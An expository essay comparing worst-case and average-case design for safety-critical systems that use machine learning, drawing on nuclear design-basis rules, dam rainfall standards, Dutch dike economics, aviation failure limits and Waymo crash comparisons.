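# Should Safety-Critical AI Be Designed for the Hardest Conditions or for Average Ones?

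## Average conditions, severe conditions and what a design is judged on

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Examples are flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, anti-lock brakes and ventilators. The definition and examples come from *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee's report for the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States. More and more of these systems contain machine learning, software that learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They include driverless cars, medical imaging systems and robots that work beside people.

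Safety-critical systems work better in some surroundings than in others. A camera captures less detail in fog, and a braking car slides further on ice. A system's "operating conditions" are everything around it that affects how well it works, such as weather, light, road type, traffic and working infrastructure. Engineers of dams, reactors and aircraft often choose a severe condition in advance and require the design to survive it, while developers of machine learning usually train and judge a system on its average performance. The dispute is over which approach should govern AI whose failures can injure or kill.

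Neither tradition guarantees perfect safety. The National Academies report defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe when its risk is below a level that society tolerates. That level can be very low. In 2022, the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

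### Three measures of performance

"Designing for average conditions" can mean two quite different things. To pin them down, list the conditions that a system may meet and call each one c. Write p(c) for the share of operating time that the system spends in condition c, and loss(c) for the harm it does there per hour. In the simplest version loss(c) is just the number of failures per hour. Three measures then come apart:

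- Performance in typical conditions is loss(c) for the commonest condition alone, say a dry road in daylight.
- Average-case performance is the sum of p(c) × loss(c) over all conditions. Fog and ice are in the sum, each weighted by how often it occurs.
- Worst-case performance is the maximum of loss(c) over a stated set of conditions. How often the hardest one occurs makes no difference.

A company that tests its cars on sunny afternoons and reports the failure rate has measured typical performance, not average performance, even if it advertises the figure as an average.

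A worst case has to be defined over a stated set of conditions, because without one a worse storm is always possible. Designing for that worst case offers no protection against conditions outside the set. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for patient groups: minimising the worst error over a list of known groups gives no direct control over the error in an unlisted group.

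Computer scientists use the same two measures to analyze algorithms. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, defines worst-case analysis as summarizing an algorithm by its worst performance on any input of a given size. Average-case analysis, the subject of *Distributional Analysis* (2020), a later chapter of the same book, averages performance over a specified distribution of inputs. With a good worst-case guarantee, users don't need to know which inputs they will meet. But Roughgarden argues that the worst case is often far too pessimistic and can rank the wrong algorithm first. The simplex method, a standard procedure for finding the best plan under linear constraints, is fast in practice, yet in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems on which its running time grows exponentially. The ellipsoid method has a much better worst case but cannot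 compete with simplex on real problems. A slow calculation does far less harm than a car that kills a pedestrian, so the case for discounting worst-case performance doesn't transfer directly to cars, but worst-case analysis can still rank the wrong car design first.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, tested three programs that find vehicles in camera images. They added controlled amounts of fog, darkness, rain and snow to real road scenes and scored each program from 0 to 1, with missed vehicles and false alarms lowering the score and 0.65 as the pass mark. In clear weather YOLO11s scored highest at 0.782, followed by Faster R-CNN at 0.734 and RT-DETR-L at 0.699. In one mixture of fog and darkness the order reversed, with RT-DETR-L at 0.667, Faster R-CNN at 0.663 and YOLO11s at 0.643, so only YOLO11s failed. Yet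 across all 4,201 weather settings, YOLO11s passed in 3,007, Faster R-CNN in 2,266 and RT-DETR-L in 489.

So the best detector depends on whether it is judged in clear weather, at one severe setting or across the whole range. The margins in fog are small, and the weather is artificial. Counting settings also doesn't give a true average, because a rare extreme counts as much as light drizzle.

### A worked example

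Suppose a driverless vehicle spends 99% of its hours in ordinary conditions, where it fails once per million hours, and 1% in severe conditions, where it fails once per thousand. (The numbers are invented.) Over a million hours, it would fail about once in the 990,000 ordinary hours and ten times in the 10,000 severe hours, so about nine tenths of its failures would happen in severe conditions.

Removing every ordinary failure would lower the total from eleven to ten, while halving the failure rate in severe hours would lower it to six. With these numbers, an engineer who wants to lower the average has good reason to work on severe conditions first. An engineer who ignores fog because "we design for the average" is actually designing for typical conditions, since a properly computed average includes the failures that happen in fog.

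If only one hour in a million were severe and everything else stayed the same, a million hours of driving would contain a single severe hour, which would add a thousandth of a failure to the total. Perfect behaviour in that hour would improve the average by about 0.1%, so it would make sense to spend the budget elsewhere. Making severe hours rarer does not change the worst-case figure.

| Failures per million hours | Severe hours are 1 in 100 | Severe hours are 1 in 1,000,000 |
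|---|---|---|
| Typical (ordinary hours only) | 1 | 1 |
| Average over all hours | about 11 | about 1.001 |
| Worst case (severe hours only) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of failures in severe hours | 91% | 0.1% |

Severe hours and ordinary hours contribute equally to the average when about one hour in a thousand is severe, because the failure rate is a thousand times higher in severe hours. In general, a condition that is N times rarer dominates the average when its loss is more than N times higher.

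This balance can shift without any change to the vehicle if the severity of the harm or the weights p(c) change. If a failure in the one-in-a-million hour killed a thousand times as many people as an ordinary failure, that hour would account for half of the average loss. If severe hours went from 1% of driving to 2%, the total would rise from eleven failures to twenty-one. The National Academies report describes the same effect of a change in weights in medicine, where developers train an imaging system on data from a university hospital and then install it in a hospital with a very different mix of patients. Cases that were rare in training become common, and the error rate goes up.

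### Why training for a low average error neglects rare cases

Averages can depend heavily on severe conditions, yet machine learning, which minimises averages, has a reputation for neglecting them. Much of the reason lies in the arithmetic of training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its average error on a set of examples. Suppose an image classifier gets 3% of common images wrong and 50% of rare ones, and rare images are 1% of the total. The rare images are about 17 times harder but 99 times rarer, so they add half a percentage point to the average error while the common ones add about three. Cutting the common error rate by a tenth therefore lowers the average more than halving the rare one. The thousandfold gap in the vehicle example cannot arise here, because no error rate can exceed 100% and the common one is already 3%.

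In *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, Yuan (2026) writes the training objective in this form, as a sum of the losses on each class of image, weighted by the class's share of the data. The experiments used 10,847 small pictures of 100 kinds of object, with 500 pictures of the most common kind and five of the rarest. Training used batches of 128 pictures, and about 94% of batches contained no example of a particular class at the rare end.

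Those batches also push the model away from the rare class. In *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) split the push that training gives each class into a reward from the class's own examples and a penalty from the examples of other classes. In a simplified starting state, the net push is proportional to the number of classes times the examples in the class, minus the total number of examples. For a class with five pictures in Yuan's data, that is 500 minus 10,847, which is negative, so training begins by making the model less likely to name that class. The formula covers only the start of training, but rare classes also fared worse at the end of Yuan's experiments, where standard training reached 66.7% accuracy on classes with more than 100 training pictures and 10.8% on classes with 20 or fewer.

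Some of that gap comes from scarcity, since five pictures are very little to learn from, however heavily they are weighted. When Yuan sampled every class equally often, accuracy on the rare classes fell slightly, to 9.2%.

An older experiment separates the two causes. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Most birds appeared on their usual background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a water bird on land. A model can therefore do well on average by relying mostly on the background. When the researchers constrained the model so that it could not fit every training image, its accuracy on new images averaged 95.7%, but in the worst group it was only 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on new ones. Minimising the average error sacrificed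 the group whose errors added least to that average. Without the constraint, the model fitted every training image perfectly, but its accuracy on new images was only 60.0% in the worst group, against 97.3% on average. It had memorised the rare examples without learning enough from them that applied to new ones.

Zhu and colleagues found both effects in a larger photo collection. Error was higher on rare classes during training, and the score then fell to roughly half its training level on new images. Gourabathina and colleagues measured a similar gap on a large set of chest X-rays, where standard training gave 88.6% average accuracy but 41.7% in the worst group.

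These tests all used image classifiers, mostly on data that researchers had deliberately unbalanced, and a driverless car has other sensors and safeguards. Developers can counter the neglect of rare cases by weighting errors by the harm they do or by using training methods that target hard cases, but the neglect happens by default. The National Academies committee concluded that current machine learning components fall short of safety-critical standards partly because they rely on statistical assumptions that "discount rare events".

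### Two engineering cultures

Members of that committee described the divide as one between professions. At a webinar reported in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said that machine learning researchers have generally focused on average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about worst-case accuracy, particularly where the system might hit a pedestrian or a worker. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who chaired the committee, said that safety engineers limit where a system operates until it is safe enough there, whereas machine learning researchers want a model that works in every environment.

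Dietterich's contrast is between judging a design by its average failure rate and judging it by its worst case. Pappas's is about which conditions to include when calculating those rates, and that choice affects both. If the vehicle in the worked example stays off the road in severe hours, its average and worst-case rates both fall to one failure per million hours of driving.

Dietterich's version is also slightly oversimplified. The committee's own test of safety is a tolerable level of risk, which combines frequency with severity. That test is closer to an average weighted by harm than to a pure worst case, and safety engineers use both approaches.

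Pappas also said that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97% accuracy, while safety-critical systems call for an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because a misread camera image doesn't necessarily cause a crash. According to the National Academies report, no learned component reaches the one-in-a-billion target alone, but engineers can be expected to reach it with the whole system, for instance by adding radar and laser sensors that still work when the camera fails.

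### Four positions

Availability is the share of time, or of requests, for which a system provides its service. A car that stays parked in fog has no failures in fog, but its availability is lower. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions in which an automated system is designed to function, such as freeways in daytime and good weather.

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what to require. Some would have a rule name a set of severe conditions, the design basis, that the system must withstand however rarely they occur. Others would add up frequency and harm over all conditions and require only that the total risk be acceptably low. A third group would restrict where the system may operate, giving up some availability to keep the hardest conditions outside the ODD. A fourth would plan for recovery, because they expect some condition eventually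 to exceed whatever limit the designers chose, and whether anyone gets hurt then depends on what the system does next. A regulator can combine these approaches, but they lead to different choices about the one-in-a-million hour in the worked example. The designers could make the vehicle able to withstand it, accept the risk, keep the vehicle parked until it passes, or ensure that a vehicle caught in it can still stop safely.

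## The case for designing to a fixed worst case

If a driverless vehicle meets its hardest conditions in one hour out of a million, failing in that hour barely changes its average performance. Supporters of a fixed design basis would require it to survive that hour, however well it performs the rest of the time. Engineers have designed dams and reactors this way for generations, so the approach can be judged on its record.

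### How engineers set a design basis

The US rule on natural hazards at nuclear plants is a simple example of designing to a fixed worst case. General Design Criterion 2, in the Code of Federal Regulations (*10 CFR 50 App A*), requires every part of a plant that is important to safety to withstand earthquakes, tornadoes, hurricanes, floods, tsunamis and seiches (waves that slosh back and forth in a lake or harbour) and still do its safety job. Designers start from the most severe event recorded at the site and in the surrounding area, then add a margin because the record is short, incomplete and not very accurate.

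Step by step, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Choose the hazards. A plant on a lake needs a seiche on its list, and a plant in a desert doesn't.
2. Find the most severe credible event of each kind. The rule on storing used reactor fuel, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Design basis external natural events*, requires applicants to collect records of each important hazard in the region and to check how reliable, accurate and complete they are.
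3. Add a margin for whatever the records may have missed.
4. Show that the design survives. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Design and Analysis Requirements*, part of a newer set of reactor rules, analysts follow each design-basis accident from its first event to a safe, stable state. The only equipment they may count on is the equipment that the plant classes as safety-related. A spare pump outside that class might well help on the day, but the analysis has to assume that it is missing.

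For dams, the severe event is usually a rainstorm. Probable maximum precipitation (PMP) is traditionally defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area in a given time. Engineers work out the flood that such a storm would cause and build the dam's spillway to pass it.

The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) traces the method to a flood in March 1913 that killed more than 600 people in Ohio, Indiana and other states. Engineers in Ohio's Miami River basin then catalogued extreme storms from around the country and worked out what each would have done in their own valley. Applying storms recorded elsewhere to the site being studied is still the core of the method.

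Analysts also increase each storm's rainfall to reflect the most moisture the air could have held. For example, if a storm dropped 200 mm of rain in an hour while the air above it held 50 mm of water as vapour, and the air at that place can hold 60 mm, they multiply the rainfall by 60/50 and get 240 mm. They cap the multiplier at 1.5. They then treat the storm as if it had happened over the dam's watershed, provided a meteorologist judges that it could have, and adjust the rainfall for mountains and local moisture. Finally, they may draw a smooth curve over the largest results.

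A single storm often determines the worst case used in design. For much of the eastern United States, it is the July 1942 storm near Smethport, Pennsylvania, which dropped 780 mm of rain in four and a half hours. The region had no regular rain gauges, and the record figure was measured with a mason jar.

Although its inputs are odd, the method sets a demanding standard. A regional study for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found that probable maximum precipitation (PMP) was two to six times higher than the one-day rainfall that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded in any year.

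### Safety factors and dangers without a probability

Bridge engineers usually express their margin as a safety factor, the ratio of the load a design can bear to the heaviest load it is expected to carry. If the heaviest expected load is 100 tonnes and the safety factor is 2, the bridge must be able to carry 200. Suppose the steel is 20% weaker than the engineers thought and the traffic is 30% heavier. The bridge can then carry 160 tonnes and has to carry 130, so it stands, and the engineers didn't need to know how likely either mistake was. A bridge with no margin could carry only 80 tonnes and would fall.

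*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are unknown or too imprecise to use. In standard accounts of structural engineering, safety factors guard against heavier loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can roughly estimate the probabilities of the first two. But the other three are faults in the calculation itself, and Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

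Even for loads and materials, the probability of extremes is hard to estimate, because the available data often fit several probability curves equally well. If loads average 100 tonnes with a standard deviation of 30, two curves that engineers commonly use, the gamma and the lognormal, both give about a 15% chance that a load will exceed 130 tonnes. But the chance of a load above 300 tonnes is about 1 in 20,000 under the lognormal curve and about 1 in 400,000 under the gamma curve. Ordinary measurements give little help in choosing between the curves, because they cluster near the average, where the two nearly coincide.

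Hansson's best example is a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to a risk analysis, the chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. The money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, and the result would be disastrous if it were. The Titanic's builders relied on watertight compartments, and the ship carried lifeboats for only about half of the people on board.

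This is a good argument for having a margin, but it is much less help in deciding how big the margin should be. It doesn't favour a safety factor of 2 over one of 3, and a builder who took it literally could keep adding lifeboats without limit. Hansson also notes that a safety factor applies to one way of failing at a time. Engineers may use one factor for bending and another for metal fatigue, so it is partly luck if the margin also covers a danger that nobody thought of.

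### A requirement that an inspector can check

Supporters also argue that a fixed design basis is easier to check than a risk limit. An inspector only has to determine whether a dam's spillway can pass the design flood. The calculation may be long, but the answer is yes or no. To check the same dam against a risk limit, the inspector needs the probability of floods far beyond anything on record. For Whittier Narrows Dam in California, the National Academies committee reproduces an estimate that the chance of rain exceeding the PMP is about 1 in 21,000 a year, with uncertainty spanning nearly three orders of magnitude. An owner who wanted to avoid an expensive new spillway could argue for the low end of that range.

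A fixed requirement also prevents developers from offsetting failures in hard conditions with better performance in easy ones. If a design is judged on its average performance, a developer can make up for failures in fog with better performance in sunshine, but a design that must meet a fog requirement has to work in fog however well it performs in sunshine.

Such a baseline is easier to bargain down before it becomes a rule. Once a regulator has written a rainfall depth into a rule, the owner of a single dam can do little about it. However, several eastern states have commissioned their own PMP studies, and some of the results are 20 to 60% below the federal figures. According to the committee, much of the reduction comes from decisions about where a few large storms, especially the 1942 Smethport storm, could have occurred. Those decisions may be right, but they show that a meteorologist's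 judgement about one storm can greatly reduce a safety requirement. Some states require only a fraction of the PMP, a practice that the Federal Emergency Management Agency has discouraged.

### When the chosen worst case is not the worst

The main objection to this approach is that a real event can exceed the design basis. When the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, received its permit in the 1960s, the design tsunami was 3.1 metres high, based on waves that reached Japan after an earthquake in Chile in 1960. In 2002 the plant's owner, Tepco, raised the figure to 5.7 metres. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 reached about 14 to 15 metres. It flooded most of the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment, cooling failed, and the cores of three reactors melted.

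Those reactors did have a margin, because the ground around them was about 10 metres above sea level, or 1.75 times the revised design height. A safety factor of 2 would have required 11.4 metres, and the water would have come over that too. Tepco's own staff had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but by 2011 the company had built no defences against such a wave. That inaction is a bigger problem for the claim that a fixed baseline resists bargaining, because it shows that a design basis everyone has already approved can become a reason not to act on bad news.

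Rainfall has also exceeded the probable maximum precipitation (PMP), which dam engineers define as the most rain that can fall. In September 1983 a storm at Prescott, Arizona, breached several small dams. Its heaviest six-hour rainfall over an area of 100 square kilometres was 14% above the PMP for general storms, the category for large weather systems.

The National Academies committee sees a more basic problem than a few low estimates, because it found no compelling physical or statistical evidence that rainfall has an upper limit. Statistical studies typically find no limit, and they find that extreme rainfalls become rarer only slowly as they get larger.

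The step that scales up a storm's rain is also doubtful, because it assumes that rain increases in proportion to moisture. Recent research suggests that in one-hour extremes, the percentage increase in rain is 1.5 to 2 times that in moisture. In the invented storm above, 20% more moisture would then bring 30 to 40% more rain, for a total of 260 to 280 mm, compared with 240 mm under the standard method. The committee called this step a plausible safety factor but found no solid scientific basis for it.

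PMP estimates are also old. National work on them stopped in 1999, and some regions have had no update for more than 60 years. Nearly all the estimates assume an unchanging climate.

The committee therefore proposed redefining probable maximum precipitation (PMP) as a depth of rain with an extremely low probability of being exceeded in any year, for a stated climate period. It roughly estimated that this exceedance probability ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million for the PMP figures now in use, so the protection provided by dams that all meet "the worst case" can differ by a factor of a thousand.

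The National Academies committee calculated that if every high-hazard dam in the country (one whose failure would probably kill people) had an exceedance probability of 1 in 10,000, the weak end of that range, about two a year would fail catastrophically. There are 16,564 such dams, so at 1 in 10 million, one would fail about every 600 years. The committee left the choice of a number to federal and state agencies and called it a "challenging societal question".

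No new figures are in force yet. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, is responsible for producing them under a 2022 law. According to NOAA's *Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation Modernization*, the first could come by June 2030 if the project is fully funded. Mahoney (2026), who leads the project, reported in *Project Updates* in October that the detailed climate simulations were still running, with the first due to finish in early to mid 2027. A working group, still in draft form, will have a subcommittee on the new definition. Funding is a worry because Mahoney had expected the main source to last only until September 2026, and one support team left at the end of that fiscal year.

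### What the defenders can reply

The same committee that strongly criticized PMP also called it a successful engineering standard, because floods beyond the design criteria have very rarely caused high-hazard structures to fail. This record is real evidence of safety, but it can't show how safe the dams are. At an annual exceedance probability of 1 in 100,000, a country with 16,564 such dams would expect about one failure every six years, and fewer in earlier decades because many dams are younger than the standard. At 1 in 10 million, it would expect almost none. A good record over 75 years is therefore evidence against the highest probabilities in the range, but it does little to distinguish among the rest.

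Defenders of fixed worst-case design can say that the method used at Fukushima was sound but the design tsunami was set too low. Criterion 2 requires extra margin because historical records are short, and a Japanese regulator that strictly enforced a similar requirement might have insisted on a higher wall. But this reply relies on hindsight. Before 2011, the plant's approved design tsunami height had been nearly doubled in a revision, and the plant stood on ground well above that height. Nothing in the procedure indicated that the figure was still far too low.

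A better reply is that the reform keeps the practice it criticises. Once the agencies have picked an exceedance probability, a dam engineer will still be given a rainfall depth and have to build a spillway that can handle it. The newer US reactor rules already work this way. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Siting Requirements*, applicants study how often hazards of each size occur at the site and allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. These estimates help set a fixed "design-basis external hazard level", and safety-related equipment must withstand hazards up to that level or be protected against them. Choosing a flood standard by weighing cost against risk is a separate approach with its own defenders, but it can also produce a fixed requirement like this.

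Hansson's argument also applies to the proposed replacement. The new definition requires an estimate of the size of a storm that comes once in 10,000 to 10 million years, but rainfall records cover roughly ten to a hundred years, so the estimate has to come from computer models. Kinder and Margo (2025), writing about dam safety programmes in *Probable Maximums Should Probably Have Rare Probabilities*, count credible extrapolation to such rare events among the technical challenges. An earlier National Academies panel reviewed PMP in 1994 and saw many of the same flaws, but advised against immediate widespread change, partly because nobody had a clearly better alternative.

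Fixing a severe condition in advance is still a reasonable practice, but it doesn't justify assuming that nothing worse can happen. Designers therefore still have to consider what would follow if something worse did happen, which is why US nuclear plants added emergency equipment after Fukushima.

### What the rule would ask of an AI system

In 2006, Hansson listed "complex new software" among the things whose probability of failure is hard to estimate adequately. The difficulty is greater for software that learns its behaviour from examples. If nobody can say how often a pedestrian detector will fail in a snowstorm, there is a case for requiring it to work in one, with a safety margin.

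For a driverless vehicle, the regulator would first list the hazards and set a fixed severity for each: dense fog, darkness, low sun, ice, traffic lights without power, perhaps a lost data connection. The safety margin could be a distance. If a car travels at 16 metres per second (about 58 km/h), takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, it covers 8 metres before braking and 32 while braking, 40 in all. With a safety factor of 1.5, its perception system would have to detect a pedestrian at 60 metres in fog of the specified severity.

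That margin would absorb a fair amount of error. If a slippery road cut braking to 3 metres per second squared and the car took a full second to react, it would need just under 59 metres to stop. It would still stop in time, and again nobody would have to estimate how likely either problem was. But the margin would not help if the detector failed at every distance to recognise a person pushing a wheelbarrow.

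A bridge that can carry 200 tonnes can also carry 100, but a detector that copes with one severe condition may fail in many others. In the weather tests by Li and colleagues, the program that did best in one harsh mixture of fog and darkness failed in most of the other weather settings. A regulator who had chosen that mixture as the design basis would have approved the program. A design basis for perception must therefore be a set of conditions, including combinations and milder cases. Reactor designers already face a version of this, since they must add the loads of normal operation and of an accident to those of the earthquake.

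The nuclear industry's practice of ignoring unclassified equipment would also work well for control systems. An analyst showing that a vehicle can handle a flooded street could not count on a remote operator, an up-to-date map or a working phone network unless the developer had qualified each of them for the same storm. This rule would be expensive to follow, but it would expose designs whose safety depends on a service that the storm is likely to knock out.

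Someone would have to compile the equivalent of the storm catalogue for driving. Just as dam engineers move recorded storms to other sites, they could take the worst incident that any vehicle has met in any city and test every other developer's vehicle against it, in simulation or on a test track. The new catalogue would probably share the old one's weakness. Surveyors measured extreme rain mostly where a flood had killed people or wrecked a railway, so storms over empty country are missing. A list built from crash reports would likewise leave out every dangerous situation that ended without a crash.

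## The case for designing to an accepted level of risk

People who favour risk-based design point out that conditions can exceed any worst case a regulator writes down. If no dike or car can survive everything, a society has to choose how much protection to buy. They think it should choose by comparing the cost of more protection with the harm it prevents.

In the version of the worked example where one hour in a million is severe, a fleet that drives 10 million hours a year has about ten failures a year in ordinary hours and one a century in severe hours. Cutting ordinary failures by 1% would prevent about ten failures a century, while making the vehicles flawless in severe hours would prevent one. If the two improvements cost the same, the developer can afford only one, and each failure kills one person, then a rule requiring the severe-hour improvement would lead to about nine more deaths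 a century than choosing the other.

### How high to build a dike

The classic calculation of this kind comes from the Netherlands. On 1 February 1953 a storm flood broke the country's sea dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. The government's commission of engineers asked mathematicians in Amsterdam how high the new dikes should be, and *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (Van Dantzig, 1956) set out a method.

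Dutch engineers used to build each dike to withstand the highest flood yet seen there. In 1939 the engineer Wemelsfelder studied fifty years of high tides at Hook of Holland. He found that the yearly chance of the sea exceeding a given height fell by a constant proportion with each extra centimetre, and he found no sign of a height that the sea could not exceed. Every dike therefore has some chance of being overtopped, and engineers have to decide how small to make that chance, given the cost of building higher.

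Van Dantzig looked for the height that makes the combined cost of dikes and floods as low as possible. In his simplest version the steps are:

1. Let h be the number of metres that engineers add to the dike. The chance of a flood in any year is then p(h) = p0 × exp(−αh), where p0 is the chance with the old dike and α measures how fast the chance falls with height.
2. Each metre costs c, so the work costs c × h. (There is also a fixed cost for starting work, which doesn't affect the best height.)
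3. A flood destroys everything behind the dike, worth V, so the expected loss is p(h) × V a year. Van Dantzig treated this as an insurance problem and asked how large a fund would cover the expected loss every year, for ever. At an interest rate of δ, the fund has to be p(h) × V/δ.
4. The total to minimise is the building cost plus the fund: c × h + p0 × exp(−αh) × V/δ.
5. At the best height, a little more dike costs exactly as much as it saves on the fund. In symbols, c = α × p(h) × V/δ. Solving for the probability gives p* = cδ/(αV).

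As an invented example, suppose a metre of dike costs 100 million, the land behind it is worth 10 billion, the interest rate is 2% and α is 2.5 per metre, so every 28 cm of dike halves the chance of a flood. Then p* is 2 million divided by 25 billion, or 1 in 12,500 a year. The expected loss is 800,000 a year, which the interest on a fund of 40 million would cover. Another metre of dike would cost 100 million and save at most the 40 million in the fund. A dike one metre lower would cost 100 million less to build but would need a fund of about 490 million.

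The best flood probability does not depend on the old one, p0. A town with a bad dike has to raise it more than a town with a good one, but both should end up at the same probability. The value of the land, V, does matter. If V doubles, the best probability halves, which takes only another 28 cm of height.

The most uncomfortable part of the calculation is valuing human lives. Van Dantzig tried doubling the material loss to account for them, which on the 1953 figures comes to about a million guilders per death. He thought this was far more than anyone would accept as a general norm, while any acceptable sum would barely raise the dike. In the end he recommended multiplying the material loss by a more or less arbitrary factor, and wanted the responsible authorities, not scientists, to choose it.

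The authorities chose less protection than the formula recommended. According to TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, a page from an engineering textbook, the best probability using the commission's figures for South Holland was about 1 in 125,000 a year. Politicians settled on 1 in 10,000, which on the same curve means a design water level about 80 cm lower. Engineers then built for that water level, so the risk calculation ended in a fixed design basis.

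The model also counted only floods that come over the top of a dike, though a dike can give way earlier if the soil in or under it fails. Engineers had expected dikes to fail less often than the design water level occurred, but river dikes designed for a level with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,250 often turned out to have a yearly chance of failure of around 1 in 100. Since 2017 Dutch standards have therefore limited the probability of flooding itself. This supports the risk-based view, because checking dikes against a design water level had missed most of the danger. But any calculated probability of failure can also miss danger if the analysts overlook a way of failing.

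The economist Eijgenraam later found a mistake in the mathematics as well. *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* calls van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong" because it returns to the same flood probability after every round of dike raising, even though the country is getting richer. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009), from CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, explains that the expected yearly loss should stay within a fixed band in a growing economy. The flood probability therefore has to fall as the land becomes more valuable.

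### How aviation ties probability to severity

Aircraft regulators also work with an accepted level of risk, but they don't calculate an optimum. The US rule sorts failures by how bad the result would be and requires worse failures to be rarer. It sets these limits in phrases such as "extremely improbable", and engineers get the numbers from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory document from the US aviation regulator, the FAA.

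| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

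The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They decided that Concorde's catastrophic system failures should total less than that tenth, or one per 10 million flight hours. Because adding up every possible failure was impractical, they later assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways of failing catastrophically and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

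The number therefore rests on a rough estimate and a round-number guess. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record in service. It still allows some accidents. If a type of aircraft flew a total of 100 million hours, one kind of catastrophic failure at the permitted limit would have about a one in ten chance of ever happening. A hundred such kinds of failure would cause about ten accidents.

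Although the limits are averages per flight hour, designers can't use easy hours to make up for hard ones. If a failure is dangerous only during landing, the design has to meet the limit for the landing, without spreading the risk over hours of cruising. Similarly, when an aircraft is approved to land in very low visibility, the analyst should usually set the probability of meeting that weather at 1. The analyst may factor in how rare a condition is only in some cases, such as the strongest gust in the design standard (1 in 100,000 per flight hour).

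If regulators applied this to driverless cars, a developer seeking approval for fog would have to meet the failure limit in fog, even if only one hour in a million was foggy. In the worked example, the rate compared with the limit would be one failure per thousand hours. Aviation's version of accepted risk is much closer to a fixed design basis than the dike formula is.

The FAA also requires more than a low probability of failure. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely the analyst thinks it is. A design whose calculated probability of failure meets the 10⁻⁹ limit still doesn't comply if experience indicates that the failure can occur. A car that relied on one camera program to notice pedestrians would probably break the single-failure rule, whatever its estimated error rate.

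### Driverless cars against human drivers

Driverless cars are usually judged against human drivers. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes a regularly updated comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. That is a reduction of 82%, or 841 crashes over the whole distance. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone fell by 95%, or 55 crashes, relative to the human estimate. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

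Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage figures for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crowded districts tend to have more crashes per mile. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes because, by a federal estimate, 32% of those crashes are never reported to police. Driverless car companies, by contrast, must report every crash with an alleged injury.

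That last adjustment makes a noticeable difference. Without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%.

Empty cars are another complication, because a taxi on its way to a pickup has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied federal crash reports from all the companies that file them and found that about half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes Jang compared and 66% of the human-driven ones. Among occupied driverless cars the share was 44%, so empty seats account for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash hurts someone. They don't explain why driverless cars crash less often.

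Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment than human drivers, and this measure avoids both problems. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and the researchers don't adjust the human count of these crashes for unreported ones.

Earlier versions of the comparison have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. According to Jang, the 2024 version covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The 2025 version covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, a technology news article in eWeek, reports that the largest reduction was 96%, for collisions between vehicles at intersections, and that the reduction for crashes with pedestrians was 92%. The reduction in injury crashes has stayed near 80% while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

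Waymo's own researchers did that work, so an outside check is more useful than another update. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, describes its check in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 68% for all crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

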